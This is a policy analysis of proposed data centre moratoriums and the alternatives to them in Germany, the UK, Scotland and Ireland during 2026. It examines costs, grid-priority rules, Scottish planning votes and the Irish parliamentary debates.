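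Langengen's argument has two weaknesses. If a pause makes computing scarcer and more expensive, people will use less of it, so some of the paused capacity would never be built anywhere. And the comparison with other countries works only for data centres that run on the British grid. In June 2026 the British government approved one in Bedfordshire that will run entirely on gas and emit 3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, according to the MP Barry Gardiner.

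### What a delay would cost

Germany shows how much money is at stake. Bitkom puts investment there at €23.5 billion for 2026, up 57% from about €15 billion the year before. A one-year halt to new permits would not remove a whole year's investment, because developers who already have permits could keep building. Spending would fall later, when the delayed projects would have been under construction, and partly recover after the pause.

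Postponing a €1 billion project by a year costs an investor who expects an 8% annual return roughly €80 million. That is substantial, but far less than the cost of losing the whole project. If a pause has no end date, the investor cannot calculate the loss and is more likely to build elsewhere, as happened around Dublin. Host towns would lose mainly construction work, since finished data centres employ few people.

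A delay can also save money. Eaton doubts that Britain is building too much, because nobody knows what future demand will be. But the same uncertainty makes it risky to build power lines and power stations for data centres that may never use them. If demand becomes clearer within a year, waiting could save more than it costs.

### Clean projects caught in the freeze

A moratorium based on size would stop both a data centre that burns gas and one with closed cooling and its own new wind farm. It might also delay the wind farm, if that depends on the data centre's contract. Germany's data centre strategy, which the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (2026) sent to parliament in March, aims for efficient data centres that run entirely on renewable electricity. A German freeze would also delay the sites meant to achieve this.

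New data centres can be more efficient than the ones they replace. If a company moved 100 MW of servers from a site with the German average PUE of 1.43 to one with a PUE of 1.2, it would save 23 MW, or about 200 GWh a year at full load. In practice the saving would be smaller, because most new data centres add to existing ones instead of replacing them.

Campaigners can answer that a moratorium would only delay a clean project. They could also propose exempting projects that meet strict conditions, such as WeMove Europe's proposed condition on renewable energy. The coalition's main text contains no such exemption.

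### Conditions on power use

Conditional permits avoid several of these problems because they let good projects go ahead immediately. Chanda wants governments to replace voluntary promises with enforceable commitments and deadlines, and to strengthen environmental safeguards so that careful operators do not have to compete with careless ones.

The wording of a clean-power condition matters, as Virtus's electricity purchases show. The company says it uses only renewable energy. Eaton explained that 17% comes through a contract with a wind farm and the rest is green electricity bought from the grid. Chanda noted that some renewable energy certificates are valid for up to 16 months, so a certificate from a windy night could cover consumption on a calm evening the following winter. Requiring operators to match their consumption with renewable generation hour by hour would prevent this and give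 them a reason to invest in batteries.

Flexibility conditions address the limits of the grid. Suppose the local grid could supply another 100 MW in all but about 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time. A data centre that agreed to use batteries or reduce its computing in those hours could connect without waiting for a new power line. But if the 88 hours fell in one cold, windless week, most batteries would run out and the operator might turn to gas or diesel generators, so the permit would have to limit their use.

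Enforcing conditions requires inspectors, reliable data and penalties. An authority with none of these can enforce a pause more easily, because anyone can see whether building work has started.

### Priority on the electricity grid

Priority rules address the conflict with housing more directly than a moratorium does, as the Dutch rules in force since 2024 show. In Frankfurt, by contrast, the local grid operator has treated all large applicants equally since 2020. Anyone who wants more than 3.5 MW applies in an annual round, and the operator divides the available capacity pro rata, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits*. The city's chamber of industry and commerce says data centre companies have secured all of it.

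Treating applicants equally, by giving each the same share of its request, favours whoever asks for the most. If data centres request 380 MW and a hospital requests 20 MW when only 100 MW is available, each gets a quarter of its request, so the data centres receive 95 MW and the hospital 5 MW. A data centre company can also ask for more than it needs, while the hospital may be unable to open with a quarter of the power it requested.

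A government could rank applicants by public need and take back reserved capacity that a customer has not used after a few years. Taking back capacity would also help with the hoarding that Leitmotiv describes, though this rule would probably be easier to write into new contracts than to impose on existing ones. Priority rules would do nothing about water use, noise or gas generators.

### Agreements with host towns

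Salvatore d'Ambrosio proposes giving host towns a voice, a share of the benefits and enforceable commitments. American community benefits agreements are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* describes them as legally binding contracts that developers negotiate with local groups before a project goes ahead. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* also recommends them, partly because developers often make quick, private deals with local authorities.

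Such an agreement could limit night-time noise and require the operator to use a closed cooling system and pay the town a fixed sum for every megawatt. If the operator broke it, the town could sue, which it cannot do over a voluntary donation. But a small town has to negotiate with one of the richest companies in the world, often without knowing how much water or power similar sites use. The town might also accept money for a project that harms its neighbours, for example because they share the same river or substation.

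Cities can turn down a bad site without freezing every project, and they can strengthen their position by acting together. Dozens of cities, including Melbourne and Phoenix, have worked on C40's *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact*, which calls for responsible planning and community benefits. One city in the C40 network, where data centres are set to double the load on the grid, now allows them only in industrial zones.

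### Building according to need

Becker, whose position is between the coalition's and the industry's, argues that Europe should build data centres but first work out what it needs them for. A health ministry, for example, would determine how much computing hospitals need, whether it has to be nearby and whether existing data centres could supply it.

The German government instead aims to double total capacity, measured by IT load. New data halls therefore count as progress even if customers leave them half idle, while better use of existing servers does not count. The government plans to first check progress towards the target at the end of the current parliamentary term.

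The main difficulty with Becker's approach is that it relies on forecasts, and officials could easily underestimate a use that turns out to be valuable. They could reduce that risk by assessing individual projects rather than setting a national quota. Developers with a confirmed customer, such as a hospital group or a university, would get grid connections before those with none. This would not require a moratorium, but it would slow the speculative projects that are hardest to justify.

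## The United Kingdom

The British government wants companies to build data centres faster and offers extra help to projects that meet certain tests. It has rejected calls for both a moratorium and a ban. Scotland runs its own planning system, and in September 2026 its parliament voted that authorities should make no decisions on hyperscale data centres until new planning guidance is ready. The vote came two weeks before the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition launched, so it cannot have been a response to the coalition's call, although the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland campaigned for both.

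### A target of 6 GW

The government wants the country to have 6 GW of "AI-ready" data centres by 2030. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute told the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, in July 2026 that Britain was nowhere near on course. Another witness, Adam Eaton, the head of Virtus, said that his company's 225 MW made up about 23% of Britain's installed IT capacity, which puts the total at just under 1 GW. The total could be higher, because Eaton's percentage may cover only commercial operators, but the country would still have to add several times its current capacity in four years.

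Developers' plans go far beyond the target. Arka Chanda of the London School of Economics, citing the energy regulator Ofgem, told the same hearing that about 20 GW of projects had reached some kind of final investment decision. That would equal 40% of Britain's peak electricity demand. A final investment decision normally means that investors have committed their money. That seems unlikely for all 20 GW, so the figure probably includes projects at an earlier stage. Chanda's research centre treats 20 GW as an upper limit and calculates that data centres at that level could cause up to 8% of the country's emissions in 2035.

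AI Growth Zones are areas the government picks for very large AI data centres. Applicants must show they have enough water for at least 500 MW of AI infrastructure, and successful ones get planning support and priority for spare grid capacity, according to O'Brien's article in the trade publication Data Centre Review, *Green Party calls for data centre moratorium across the UK*. Scottish sites also get an electricity discount of £24 per megawatt-hour, the largest in the country, as Connor (2026) notes in *So here is the future for Scotland*, a hostile post on a campaign website. A 500 MW site running at full load all year would use 4.4 million megawatt-hours and save about £105 million.

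The UK has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024. This status entitles them to government support during cyberattacks, environmental disasters and IT outages. It does not give them priority over households for water or electricity.

In England, developers can also bypass the local council by asking the government to treat a data centre as a nationally significant infrastructure project, which a minister decides on instead. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025) that a National Policy Statement is supposed to set out the policy for these decisions and the thresholds or other factors that make a data centre nationally significant. The responsible department hoped to publish a draft soon after that November 2025 debate, but campaigners were still complaining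 in late August 2026 that it had not appeared. The draft has since been published, and the public can comment on it until 8 January 2027.

The Data Centre Covenant is a set of tests that the government encourages all data centres to meet. The most strategic ones must meet them to get additional government support, according to the government's reply to Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres*, a petition on Parliament's website. The tests cover the energy system, energy and water use, investment in host communities, jobs and British supply chains, and national security. In October 2026, the government also encouraged operators to publish their water and energy performance every year, whereas the EU makes reporting compulsory for large data centres.

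The policy statement comes closest so far to the framework that the charity Global Action Plan wants before building resumes. But it is mainly a guide to weighing the need for a large project against the harm it would do. Unless the final version also settles how many data centres the country should have, it will not meet the charity's condition.

### The first calls for a pause

The earliest calls for a moratorium came from Scotland, where developers had proposed 24 large sites by June 2026. Scottish ministers control planning in Scotland, while the British government controls most energy policy. A project could therefore get a grid connection and cheap electricity through the British government and still fail to get planning permission.

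Action to Protect Rural Scotland and the Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland wrote to ministers in December 2025 asking for a pause in planning decisions on hyperscale data centres. They wanted the government to use the time to analyse the cumulative effects on the grid, energy prices and climate targets, write planning guidance, and make environmental impact assessments compulsory, as Jones (2026) recalls in *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next*. In March a coalition of more than 70 organisations called for an immediate moratorium in Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *SCCS data centres letter to First Minister March 2026* (2026), which also noted that ministers had no central list of the applications.

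Scotland's national planning framework classes "green data centres" as infrastructure of national importance but does not define them. Edinburgh's councillors objected to the missing definition and voted 51 to 10 to have officials study whether the city could temporarily ban new data centres until a definition or better national guidance existed, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

In June 2026, after rejecting a data centre on the site of a former RBS building, the council asked the Scottish Government for a moratorium. Officials had warned that the council could not ban applications outright and that a policy of refusing them all would probably be challenged in court, according to *Scotland could block hyperscale data centres* in the political magazine Holyrood. East Ayrshire council also objected to the projects.

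The Scottish Greens took the demand to the First Minister, John Swinney, on 18 and 25 June, asking ministers to stop approvals until there was a national plan. Swinney did not commit to a moratorium on either occasion. The 24 Scottish proposals would need 6,000 MW, more than one and a half times Scotland's peak demand, according to the Scottish Greens' *Greens call for halt to spread of hyperscale data centres*. Developers will probably not build all of them, but the comparison shows why the issue is so much bigger in Scotland than in England. The Scottish proposals alone would meet the British government's target for the whole UK.

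In early July, the National Council of Swinney's own Scottish National Party (SNP), the body that makes party policy, backed a temporary moratorium on all data centre applications not yet approved, according to IET's *Scotland mulls AI data centre ban as energy concerns grow*. The SNP governs Scotland with 57 of the 129 members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs), so this was the most important endorsement of the idea in Britain so far, but it did not bind ministers. Adshead (2026), in *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma*, saw a problem for Andy Burnham, now the prime minister, who favours giving power to the regions but whose government treats data centres as critical national infrastructure.

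Scottish ministers said they were reviewing their options, including a possible pause on applications, according to the law firm CMS. On 17 August they ordered councils to notify them of any application for a data centre above 50 MW within seven days of accepting it as valid. The order, set out in the Scottish Government's letter to local authorities, *Planning* (2026), covered pending applications as well as new ones. The Greens welcomed it but objected that councils could still approve the projects.

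### The government's answer to the Greens

At Westminster, the demand for a pause comes from the Greens and the left of the Labour Party. In an early day motion of 25 August 2026, Burgon (2026), a Labour MP, called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres while the government works with communities to assess their effects on the environment, public health and infrastructure. Early day motions let MPs record their opinions, and the House of Commons rarely debates them.

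By early September Burgon's motion had 20 signatures, about 3% of all MPs. Eleven came from Labour members, five from Greens, two from independents, and one each from Jeremy Corbyn of Your Party and Sorcha Eastwood of Northern Ireland's Alliance Party. No Conservative, Liberal Democrat, SNP or Reform UK member had signed, so the motion has far too little support to worry the government.

Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, asked Burnham on 28 August to pause the construction of new data centres. The party would exempt small, local facilities but does not appear to have set a precise size limit. It also wants operators to report their water and electricity use, and it calls for stricter environmental standards and more say for communities. The timing had much to do with water, as 71% of England was in drought at the end of August and about 30 million people were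 living under temporary restrictions on water use.

The evidence on water supports part of Polanski's case. O'Brien cites an estimate that 200 data centres in England use 1,125 million litres a year, less than 1% of what non-household customers consume. That is less than a tenth of the Öko-Institut's estimate for Germany. The relative size of the two industries doesn't explain so large a difference, so the English figure may well be too low. The South East has 38 of the 50 sites that use the most water, and use in that region rose by 170% between 2021 and 2025. Some water companies have already refused to supply data centres. The Environment Agency, which regulates water use in England, wants developers to consider the water supply when choosing sites, but it has not asked for a moratorium.

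Polanski's objection that critical infrastructure status puts data centres on a par with hospitals was weaker, because the status gives them no automatic priority for water. The AI Growth Zones offer priority for grid capacity, but under a separate policy.

The government rejected the proposal the same day. A spokesperson told the BBC that a pause would send investment and good jobs abroad, leave Britain dependent on foreign computing, and "be a disaster for jobs and national security". The spokesperson also said that opposing a pause did not mean "a blank cheque for Big Tech", as Sheera (2026) reports in *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres*.

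The investment argument is the familiar objection that projects will move elsewhere. The national security argument is less convincing as a reply to this proposal, because the Greens would still let companies build small data centres, and a ministry or a hospital group does not normally need hundreds of megawatts.

Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a non-profit that takes technology companies to court, welcomed any slowdown but thought the government could act without one. In Hegarty (2026), *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party's call to "put the brakes"*, Curling argued that ministers and councils can already insist that developers pay the full costs of their projects. At a minimum, Curling wanted every hyperscale developer to build enough new renewable energy and storage to power its site completely, which few could do soon.

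In August, a Liberal Democrat councillor's public petition asked for a moratorium on data centres and battery storage outside the AI Growth Zones. This would have protected farmland while leaving the government free to put the largest sites in the zones. Lidstone's petition calls for an immediate ban on building AI data centres, including those already approved. It had 14,060 signatures in late November. The government has to reply to any petition with more than 10,000 signatures, but Parliament only considers a debate at 100,000.

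In its reply to Lidstone, the government said it had no plans for a ban and repeated that Britain must not depend on overseas infrastructure. It argued that the planning system already protects the public, because authorities can refuse a data centre whose harms cannot be adequately reduced. This argument does not address the sites' cumulative demand, although the government acknowledged in its October statement that concentrated building can strain national resources.

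### The Scottish vote of 16 September

The Scottish Greens used their debating time on 16 September to propose a moratorium on planning applications for new hyperscale data centres. It would last until the government had produced a new strategy and updated guidance that considered the cumulative effects on energy demand and the environment. Hundreds of people had protested outside the parliament earlier that month.

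On the morning of the debate, Hannah Mary Goodlad, the minister responsible for planning, announced that every new data centre above 50 MW would need an environmental impact assessment. Until then, councils had decided case by case whether to require one, as they still do for smaller sites. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) presents the change as a way to give developers "a level playing field" and make sure authorities consider serious effects from the outset. Campaigners had asked for this requirement, and more than 500 of their supporters had emailed MSPs about it in the week before.

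Every party proposed amendments to the Greens' motion, but only Labour's included a delay to planning decisions, according to Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026). The amendments removed the Greens' wording, and with it the word "moratorium". MSPs then voted on the combined text:

| Party | Vote on the amended motion |
|---|---|
| SNP | For |
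| Scottish Labour | For |
| Liberal Democrats | For |
| Scottish Greens | Abstained |
| Conservatives | Against |
| Reform UK | Against |

The Greens abstained on a motion they had started because it no longer contained its strongest demand. Labour's position was also odd, since Scottish Labour supplied the wording for a pause less than three weeks after a Labour government in London had called one a disaster. *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (Arthur, 2026), a post by a Labour MP, credits the party's amendment with pushing ministers to act.

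Two Reform UK MSPs raised concerns about data centres over the summer. One lodged a motion in July about residents' worries over water, jobs and the electricity grid (MacDougall, 2026, *Representing Concerns over Scottish Data Centres*), and the other, Graham Simpson, led a debate on 3 September about diesel fumes and the loss of green space. The party's vote against the final text does not prove that it had changed its mind, because the text also covered AI regulation, changes to business taxes and a share of the profits for communities, any of which could have put off Reform or the Conservatives.

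*Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) reproduces the text, which ends with Parliament calling on the government to report on the planning guidance by the end of 2026 and publish it in full within 12 months. Parliament also "believes that no decisions on planning or consenting" should be made before the guidance is complete.

MSPs also want the guidance to define a hyperscale data centre clearly, set environmental standards, and clarify the effects on communities. They want developers to show how they would minimise emissions and avoid affecting water use. They say decisions "must be based on community consent", which goes beyond the Aarhus Convention and would be hard for a council to apply, because planning law requires councils to judge proposals against the development plan and other relevant considerations. Local opposition alone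 is not usually enough to refuse a proposal.

The text gives ministers up to 12 months, but an earlier paragraph welcomes the government's promise of guidance by the end of the year. Goodlad told MSPs that ministers would keep to the earlier date, which would make the pause about 15 weeks long. If they take the full 12 months, it could last until September 2027.

### Whether decisions are on hold

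Most reports treated the vote as a pause. Euronews' *Scotland puts brakes on hyperscale AI data centre boom* (2026) went furthest, presenting it as a halt to new approvals, while Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026) more cautiously reported that Scotland had "backed" a temporary pause. Some reported that nothing had changed, a claim Jones rejects.

The vote had no legal force. A motion of the Scottish Parliament expresses its opinion, as the word "believes" shows, and puts pressure on the government, but it does not change planning law or bind councils. To put decisions on hold, ministers would have to use their own powers, either by taking over an individual application ("calling it in") or by directing councils to temporarily withhold permission for a whole class of development.

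Ministers did neither that day. The next day, MSPs asked again whether councils could approve a data centre before the end of the year. According to Friends of the Earth Scotland, the government repeatedly answered that this was "unlikely" but would not use its powers to rule out an approval. Jones had expected more, and said after the vote that ministers must urgently call in the applications closest to a decision.

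An application in Larbert, a town between Edinburgh and Glasgow, tested this. The developer Apatura wants to build a 300 MW data centre campus there on a 55-acre site, at a cost of almost £1 billion, according to *Apatura submits plans for Larbert data centre campus* (Tarre, 2026). The land belongs to Scottish Enterprise, the government's economic development agency, and the local plan already sets it aside for business use. Apatura expects the project to support more than 5,000 jobs a year during construction. The Greens object that the campus would have 200 diesel generators next to a care home, where some residents depend on ventilators. On the evening of the vote, a crowd filled a sports hall in Larbert for a hearing on the application.

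Falkirk Council was due to decide by 4 October, well before the guidance could be ready, so Stop Climate Chaos Scotland asked Goodlad on 29 September how ministers would prevent a decision. The delay appeared to depend on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council, according to the group's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026).

Such an agreement is fragile. Scottish councils normally have four months to decide on a large application, after which the developer can appeal to ministers as if the council had refused. The two sides can agree to extend the period, as seems to have happened in Larbert, but a less patient developer could appeal. Ministers or their planning inspectors would then decide, and could presumably wait for the guidance.

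The letter describes a similar gap in the rule on environmental assessments. Goodlad had told MSPs that the rule would apply to existing applications as well as new ones, but the legal text mentions only new ones. If ministers do not correct this, the projects closest to approval could be exempt.

The Larbert application was apparently still undecided in late November. The Scottish Greens' page *Stop Larbert hyperscale data centre* (2026), updated on 25 November, was still collecting objections to send to the council. So the informal pause seems to have held there for at least seven weeks past the original deadline.

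### How near Scotland came to a moratorium

Scotland came closer to a moratorium than any other part of the United Kingdom, but it does not have one. Ministers took two binding steps, and neither prevents a council from approving a data centre:

| Step in 2026 | Binding | Effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of applications above 50 MW (17 August) | Yes | None, but ministers learn of projects early enough to step in |
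| Vote for no decisions before guidance (16 September) | No | Delay, if councils and developers cooperate |
| Environmental assessment above 50 MW (from 17 September) | Yes | Delay while developers prepare the assessment |
| National planning guidance (promised by the end of the year) | Councils must take it into account | Depends on what it contains |

The Scottish Greens held up New York State as a model. Over the summer, the state introduced a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centres that need 50 MW or more, to give the authorities time to write stronger standards (Scottish Greens, *New York AI Data Centre pause sets crucial example*). The Scottish Parliament chose a similar purpose, and Scottish ministers already use the same 50 MW threshold in their planning directions. But ministers have not issued an order that councils must obey, though they could have done so in September without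 passing a law.

The Scottish government had reasons not to impose a formal moratorium. Its programme for the year includes a plan to attract "responsible green data centre investment", and a moratorium would have signalled the opposite to investors. Business critics had already warned the SNP in July that a moratorium would undermine growth. An informal delay of a few months gave campaigners much of what they wanted without doing much harm to that policy. The developer in Larbert also had good reason to accept the delay, because a permit granted against the will of Parliament would have invited a legal challenge.

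Even a binding version of the motion would have been narrower than what the European coalition demands. It would have applied to planning decisions, so developers who already had permission could have kept building. It would also have ended when the guidance came out, even if the guidance favoured developers. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wants the government to first consult the public on whether Scotland needs any data centres above 50 MW and what for, and to commission an independent analysis of their effects on the grid and the climate targets. The motion includes neither demand, though both are much closer to the coalition's idea of a democratic decision.

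### After the days of action

No British party or council appears to have changed its position because of the protests on 6 and 7 November. The Greens, the SNP's National Council, Scottish Labour and Edinburgh council had all taken their positions by mid-September. The British government has held to its refusal. In Scotland the issue was still open on 24 November. Holyrood's *Hyper-critical* (2026) said that day that data centres looked like "a done deal" because of their economic importance, but that the grassroots campaign against them was growing.

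A petition for a Scottish moratorium was also still before Parliament in November. Jones submitted it in July for Action to Protect Rural Scotland, under the title *Moratorium on planning applications for all hyperscale data centres* (Jones, 2026). On 8 October the petitions committee agreed to ask the government for more information and to ask the committee responsible for planning whether it intended to look into the matter, but neither step commits anyone to a pause.

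Westminster's Environmental Audit Committee began an inquiry into data centres in February 2026 and does not seem to have reported yet. At a hearing on 10 June, it questioned Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan, the industry body techUK and the data centre operator nLighten. One committee member, the Green MP Adrian Ramsay, has signed Burgon's motion, but that is weak evidence of what the committee as a whole will recommend. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so even if the committee reports in December, the government might reply only after the consultation on the National Policy Statement has closed.

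## Ireland and the rest of the EU

Irish opposition parties called for a moratorium five years before the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition existed. The government refused one again in June 2026, and nothing suggests that the Dublin march in November changed its position. In Germany the main dispute is over a bill to loosen efficiency rules, so parties have mostly taken sides on how companies should run data centres rather than on whether they may build them.

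### Ireland's plan for green energy parks

Ireland's national plan is the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Large Energy User Action Plan* (LEAP). Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, and Darragh O'Brien, the minister for climate and energy, published it on 13 January 2026, a month after the energy regulator ended the halt to new data centre connections. It covers chip factories and pharmaceutical plants as well as data centres. The EU and Germany have set targets for data centre capacity, but the summary of LEAP contains none.

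The main idea is the green energy park, where large electricity users would set up near wind or solar farms. The government expects each planned park to have hundreds of megawatts of demand, mostly after 2030, and will write a national planning statement for the parks. A company could develop a park itself, or a state body could coordinate the investment. Developers may still build elsewhere if they follow planning policy, though the government expects few opportunities around Dublin in the short term.

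A data centre near a wind farm needs less capacity on the long power lines to Dublin, but its developer must still add a lot of wind power. Under the regulator's 80% rule, a site that draws a steady 200 MW must match an average of 160 MW with new Irish renewable generation. Irish onshore wind farms produce a little over a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the developer would need roughly 570 MW of new turbines. In calm weather the site would still depend on the grid, batteries or its own generators.

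The plan allows for little new data centre capacity before 2030. Grid companies will invest at "unprecedented levels" until then, but not in extra infrastructure for data centres that don't yet have a connection contract. Those data centres would have to find an underused part of the grid, take over another customer's connection or wait. Most growth up to 2030 will therefore probably come from data centres that already have contracts, and a moratorium on new connections would do little to slow it.

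The government also wants large users to be more flexible. By 2027, the regulator and the grid companies are to design contracts under which a data centre draws power when renewables are plentiful and cuts back when they are scarce or the grid is full. This would make better use of existing lines. But an operator might cut its demand on the grid by starting gas generators, which would only move the emissions from a power station to the data centre.

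Another measure would let companies build private power lines, for example between a wind farm and a data centre. In March 2026, Jennifer Whitmore, the Social Democrats' climate spokesperson, raised concerns about the bill's effect on electricity supply and demand (Social Democrats, 2026). On the same day, community groups held a national day of action on data centres, eight months before the European one.

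Burke and O'Brien denied "rolling out the red carpet" for data centres and said the plan gave the sector certainty (Irish Examiner, *Plan approval doesn't show Ireland 'rolling out the red carpet'*). In an editorial, The Irish Times (2026) called the plan welcome, if belated, but said it left important questions unanswered.

One of these questions is how strictly the government will apply its own principles. LEAP repeats that "islanded" data centres, which are not connected to the electricity grid, are not in line with national policy. Yet in June 2026 Westmeath County Council gave planning permission for a 608-hectare data centre project that is expected to rely mainly on gas-powered fuel cells and solar power. Roderic O'Gorman, the leader of the Green Party, told parliament that the project would emit 493,000 tonnes of CO2 a year.

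An efficient gas plant that emitted 493,000 tonnes a year would generate about 1.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, or a steady 160 MW. That is almost a fifth of the electricity all Irish data centres used in 2025. If the site has no grid connection, the council has approved the kind of project that national policy discourages. If it has one, the regulator's rule on renewable electricity should apply.

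### The Dáil debate of 17 June

On 17 June 2026 the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, debated a Labour Party motion for a moratorium on building data centres. The motion also called for a levy on data centres to recover the costs they add to other customers' bills. In *Labour motion to tackle data centres to be debated Wednesday* (2026), the party asked for targeted energy credits for households.

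Ciarán Ahern, Labour's climate spokesperson, argued that data centres use so much electricity that gas plants set the wholesale price more often, which makes power more expensive for everyone. Ahern also said data centres' share of Irish electricity could rise from 22% to 30% by 2030 and eventually to 55%.

The 30% figure is close to the forecast from EirGrid, the grid operator. To reach 55%, data centres would have to use about 31 terawatt-hours a year, four times their 2025 consumption, even if all other customers used no more than in 2025. EirGrid expects them to use less than half that in 2034. The 55% figure is better understood as what might happen if developers built nearly everything they have proposed.

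O'Brien tabled a counter-motion and said he "profoundly" disagreed with parts of Labour's text. Matthews (2026) reports in *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland* that the government would not accept the motion. O'Brien thought insulating and modernising homes was a better way to protect families from high bills. Another minister, Catherine Ardagh, called data centres central to the modern economy and said the government remained committed to their sustainable development. Labour's Conor Sheehan compared that idea to "sustainable smoking" (*Government plan for sustainable data centres is like ‘sustainable smoking’, TD says*, The Irish Times, 2026).

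The two sides disagreed most clearly about jobs. O'Brien cited the roughly 185,000 people who work in Ireland's information technology sector and compared data centres to car factories in Germany, which also use a lot of energy. Ahern replied that most of the 19,500 jobs attributed directly to data centres are temporary construction jobs, and put the number of lasting jobs at about 3,000.

Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. O'Brien's argument depends on how many of the 185,000 jobs would leave if new data centres went elsewhere. Software engineers in Dublin can use servers in Sweden, whereas car workers have to be at the factory. Technology companies may still prefer a country that also welcomes their data centres, so there is some risk, but the comparison with car factories exaggerates it.

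Ruth Coppinger of the left-wing party Solidarity said that households pay twice as much per unit of electricity as data centres. The price difference alone does not show that households subsidise data centres, because large customers connect at high voltage and hardly use the local network, so each unit costs less to supply. To establish whether they do, a regulator would have to compare the costs data centres cause with the charges they pay.

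The levy would help households sooner than a moratorium, which would not affect data centres already running. A levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, for example, would have raised about €77 million from data centres' consumption in 2025, or around €40 for each of Ireland's almost two million households. The levy would also leave the government free to approve new sites, but O'Brien rejected it along with the moratorium.

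### What the Irish parties would pause

Labour has described its moratorium in different ways. The motion concerned building, but on the day of the debate Labour's *Government Burying Their Heads in the Sand on Data Centres* (2026) asked for a moratorium on new connections until it is certain that data centres do not affect the climate targets. Three weeks later, after official statistics showed that data centres' consumption had grown by 10% in a year, Labour's *Government inertia intolerable* (2026) called for one on new construction.

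A halt to construction would stop a project that has planning permission and a connection contract but has not started work, while a halt to new connections would not affect it. Most growth before 2030 will probably come from such projects and from existing sites that fill up, so whether Labour's moratorium has any effect this decade could depend on which kind of halt it imposes.

The Social Democrats made a similar proposal as early as September 2021. RTÉ's *Dáil motion to pause construction of data centres* reports that they wanted time to assess the effects. According to her published speech, Labour's Ivana Bacik supported a Social Democrats motion in the Dáil that called for a moratorium on data centre development and planning decisions until the economic, environmental and energy risks had been analysed. The motion also listed conditions that resemble the regulator's later rules, such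 as on-site generation and a willingness to use less power when the grid is under strain.

O'Gorman told the Dáil in June 2026 that Eamon Ryan, a former Green leader, had stopped new data centre connections after 2022. Ryan was energy minister during the halt around Dublin, but the regulator had ordered it in November 2021 because of the state of the grid. O'Gorman criticised the present government for trying to attract more AI data centres, but in the published remarks he did not explicitly support Labour's moratorium.

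Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, also called for a moratorium while Ryan was minister. The party's *Government’s red carpet rollout for data centres risks the lights going out* records that Darren O'Rourke, then its environment spokesperson, wanted one until the government had analysed the risks to the economy, the environment and energy security.

It is less clear whether Sinn Féin still holds that position. In April 2026 Lynn Boylan, one of its members of the European Parliament, launched a billboard campaign about the effects of data centres on housing and energy bills. *Data centres using more electricity than Dublin and Meath combined* (Finnerty, 2026) quotes her as calling the concentration of data centres in Ireland "disproportionate". Boylan also debated Malcolm Byrne of the governing party Fianna Fáil in The Irish Times' *Should we put a pause on data centre development?*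 (2026). Neither the campaign nor the debate establishes what the party's policy is.

Even if the opposition parties agreed on a text, they would not have enough votes to pass it. Sinn Féin, Labour, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the alliance of People Before Profit and Solidarity won 65 of the Dáil's 174 seats at the 2024 election. A moratorium would need support from government parties or many independents.

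### A bill nine days after the march

On 16 November 2026, nine days after the march in Dublin, the left-wing party People Before Profit announced a bill to ban planning permission for new data centres. Paul Murphy, one of its members of the Dáil, said the party would introduce it during the current parliamentary term. He called data centres "energy vampires" and cited the demonstrators' objections to algorithms that harm children and take workers' jobs, according to *PBP pledge ban on "energy vampire" data centres* (Finnerty, 2026).

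The bill would prohibit new permissions until Ireland reaches its national climate objective, which Irish law defines as a climate-neutral economy by the end of 2050 at the latest. The prohibition could therefore last 24 years. It is technically a moratorium because it would end once the objective is met, but it amounts to a ban for a developer deciding where to build now.

The bill differs from the coalition's demand in other ways. Murphy mentioned no minimum size, so a small commercial server hall might need an exemption. Lifting the prohibition would depend on emissions from the whole economy, rather than on a democratic decision about how much computing the country needs. Data centres that ran entirely on renewable electricity could remain prohibited if farming and transport emitted too much greenhouse gas. The bill would also leave existing permissions in force, whereas the coalition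 wants to pause construction.

A complete national halt would probably conflict with the Cloud and AI Development Act if the EU adopted it as proposed. The more immediate obstacle is the Irish government, which defeated an earlier bill from the party.

People Before Profit's Bríd Smith introduced that bill about five years ago to stop new data centres and fossil fuel infrastructure. The party's position therefore predates the European campaign, although the march gave it a good occasion to try again. Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland said the organisation supports a planning moratorium and called a pause "sensible and legitimate".

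Local councillors do not always follow their party's national position. In Drogheda, north of Dublin, a developer has proposed a 36 MW data centre on the bank of the River Boyne, and the heritage body An Taisce objected. Eolann Aiken of the local campaign said that councillors, including some from Labour and Sinn Féin, had spoken favourably of the project and mentioned local regeneration and development. Aiken contrasted them with "the only local party" to back the objection, presumably People Before Profit, so this is a rival's account. Still, a councillor could plausibly support a national pause and also want investment in their own town.

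The government showed no sign of moving towards a moratorium. In the week after the march, Dublin hosted an informal meeting of EU leaders with AI sovereignty high on the agenda, as Wade notes. Ireland was also still drafting the Council's position on the Act.

### Councils that tried to stop data centres

South Dublin County Council banned new data centres in 2022 by amending its development plan at the suggestion of Madeleine Johansson, a People Before Profit councillor. The government ordered the council to remove the ban. The Echo's *Protest outside Minister’s office over data centre ruling* reports that it conflicted with the regional strategy, which promotes Ireland as a sustainable location for data centres "at appropriate locations".

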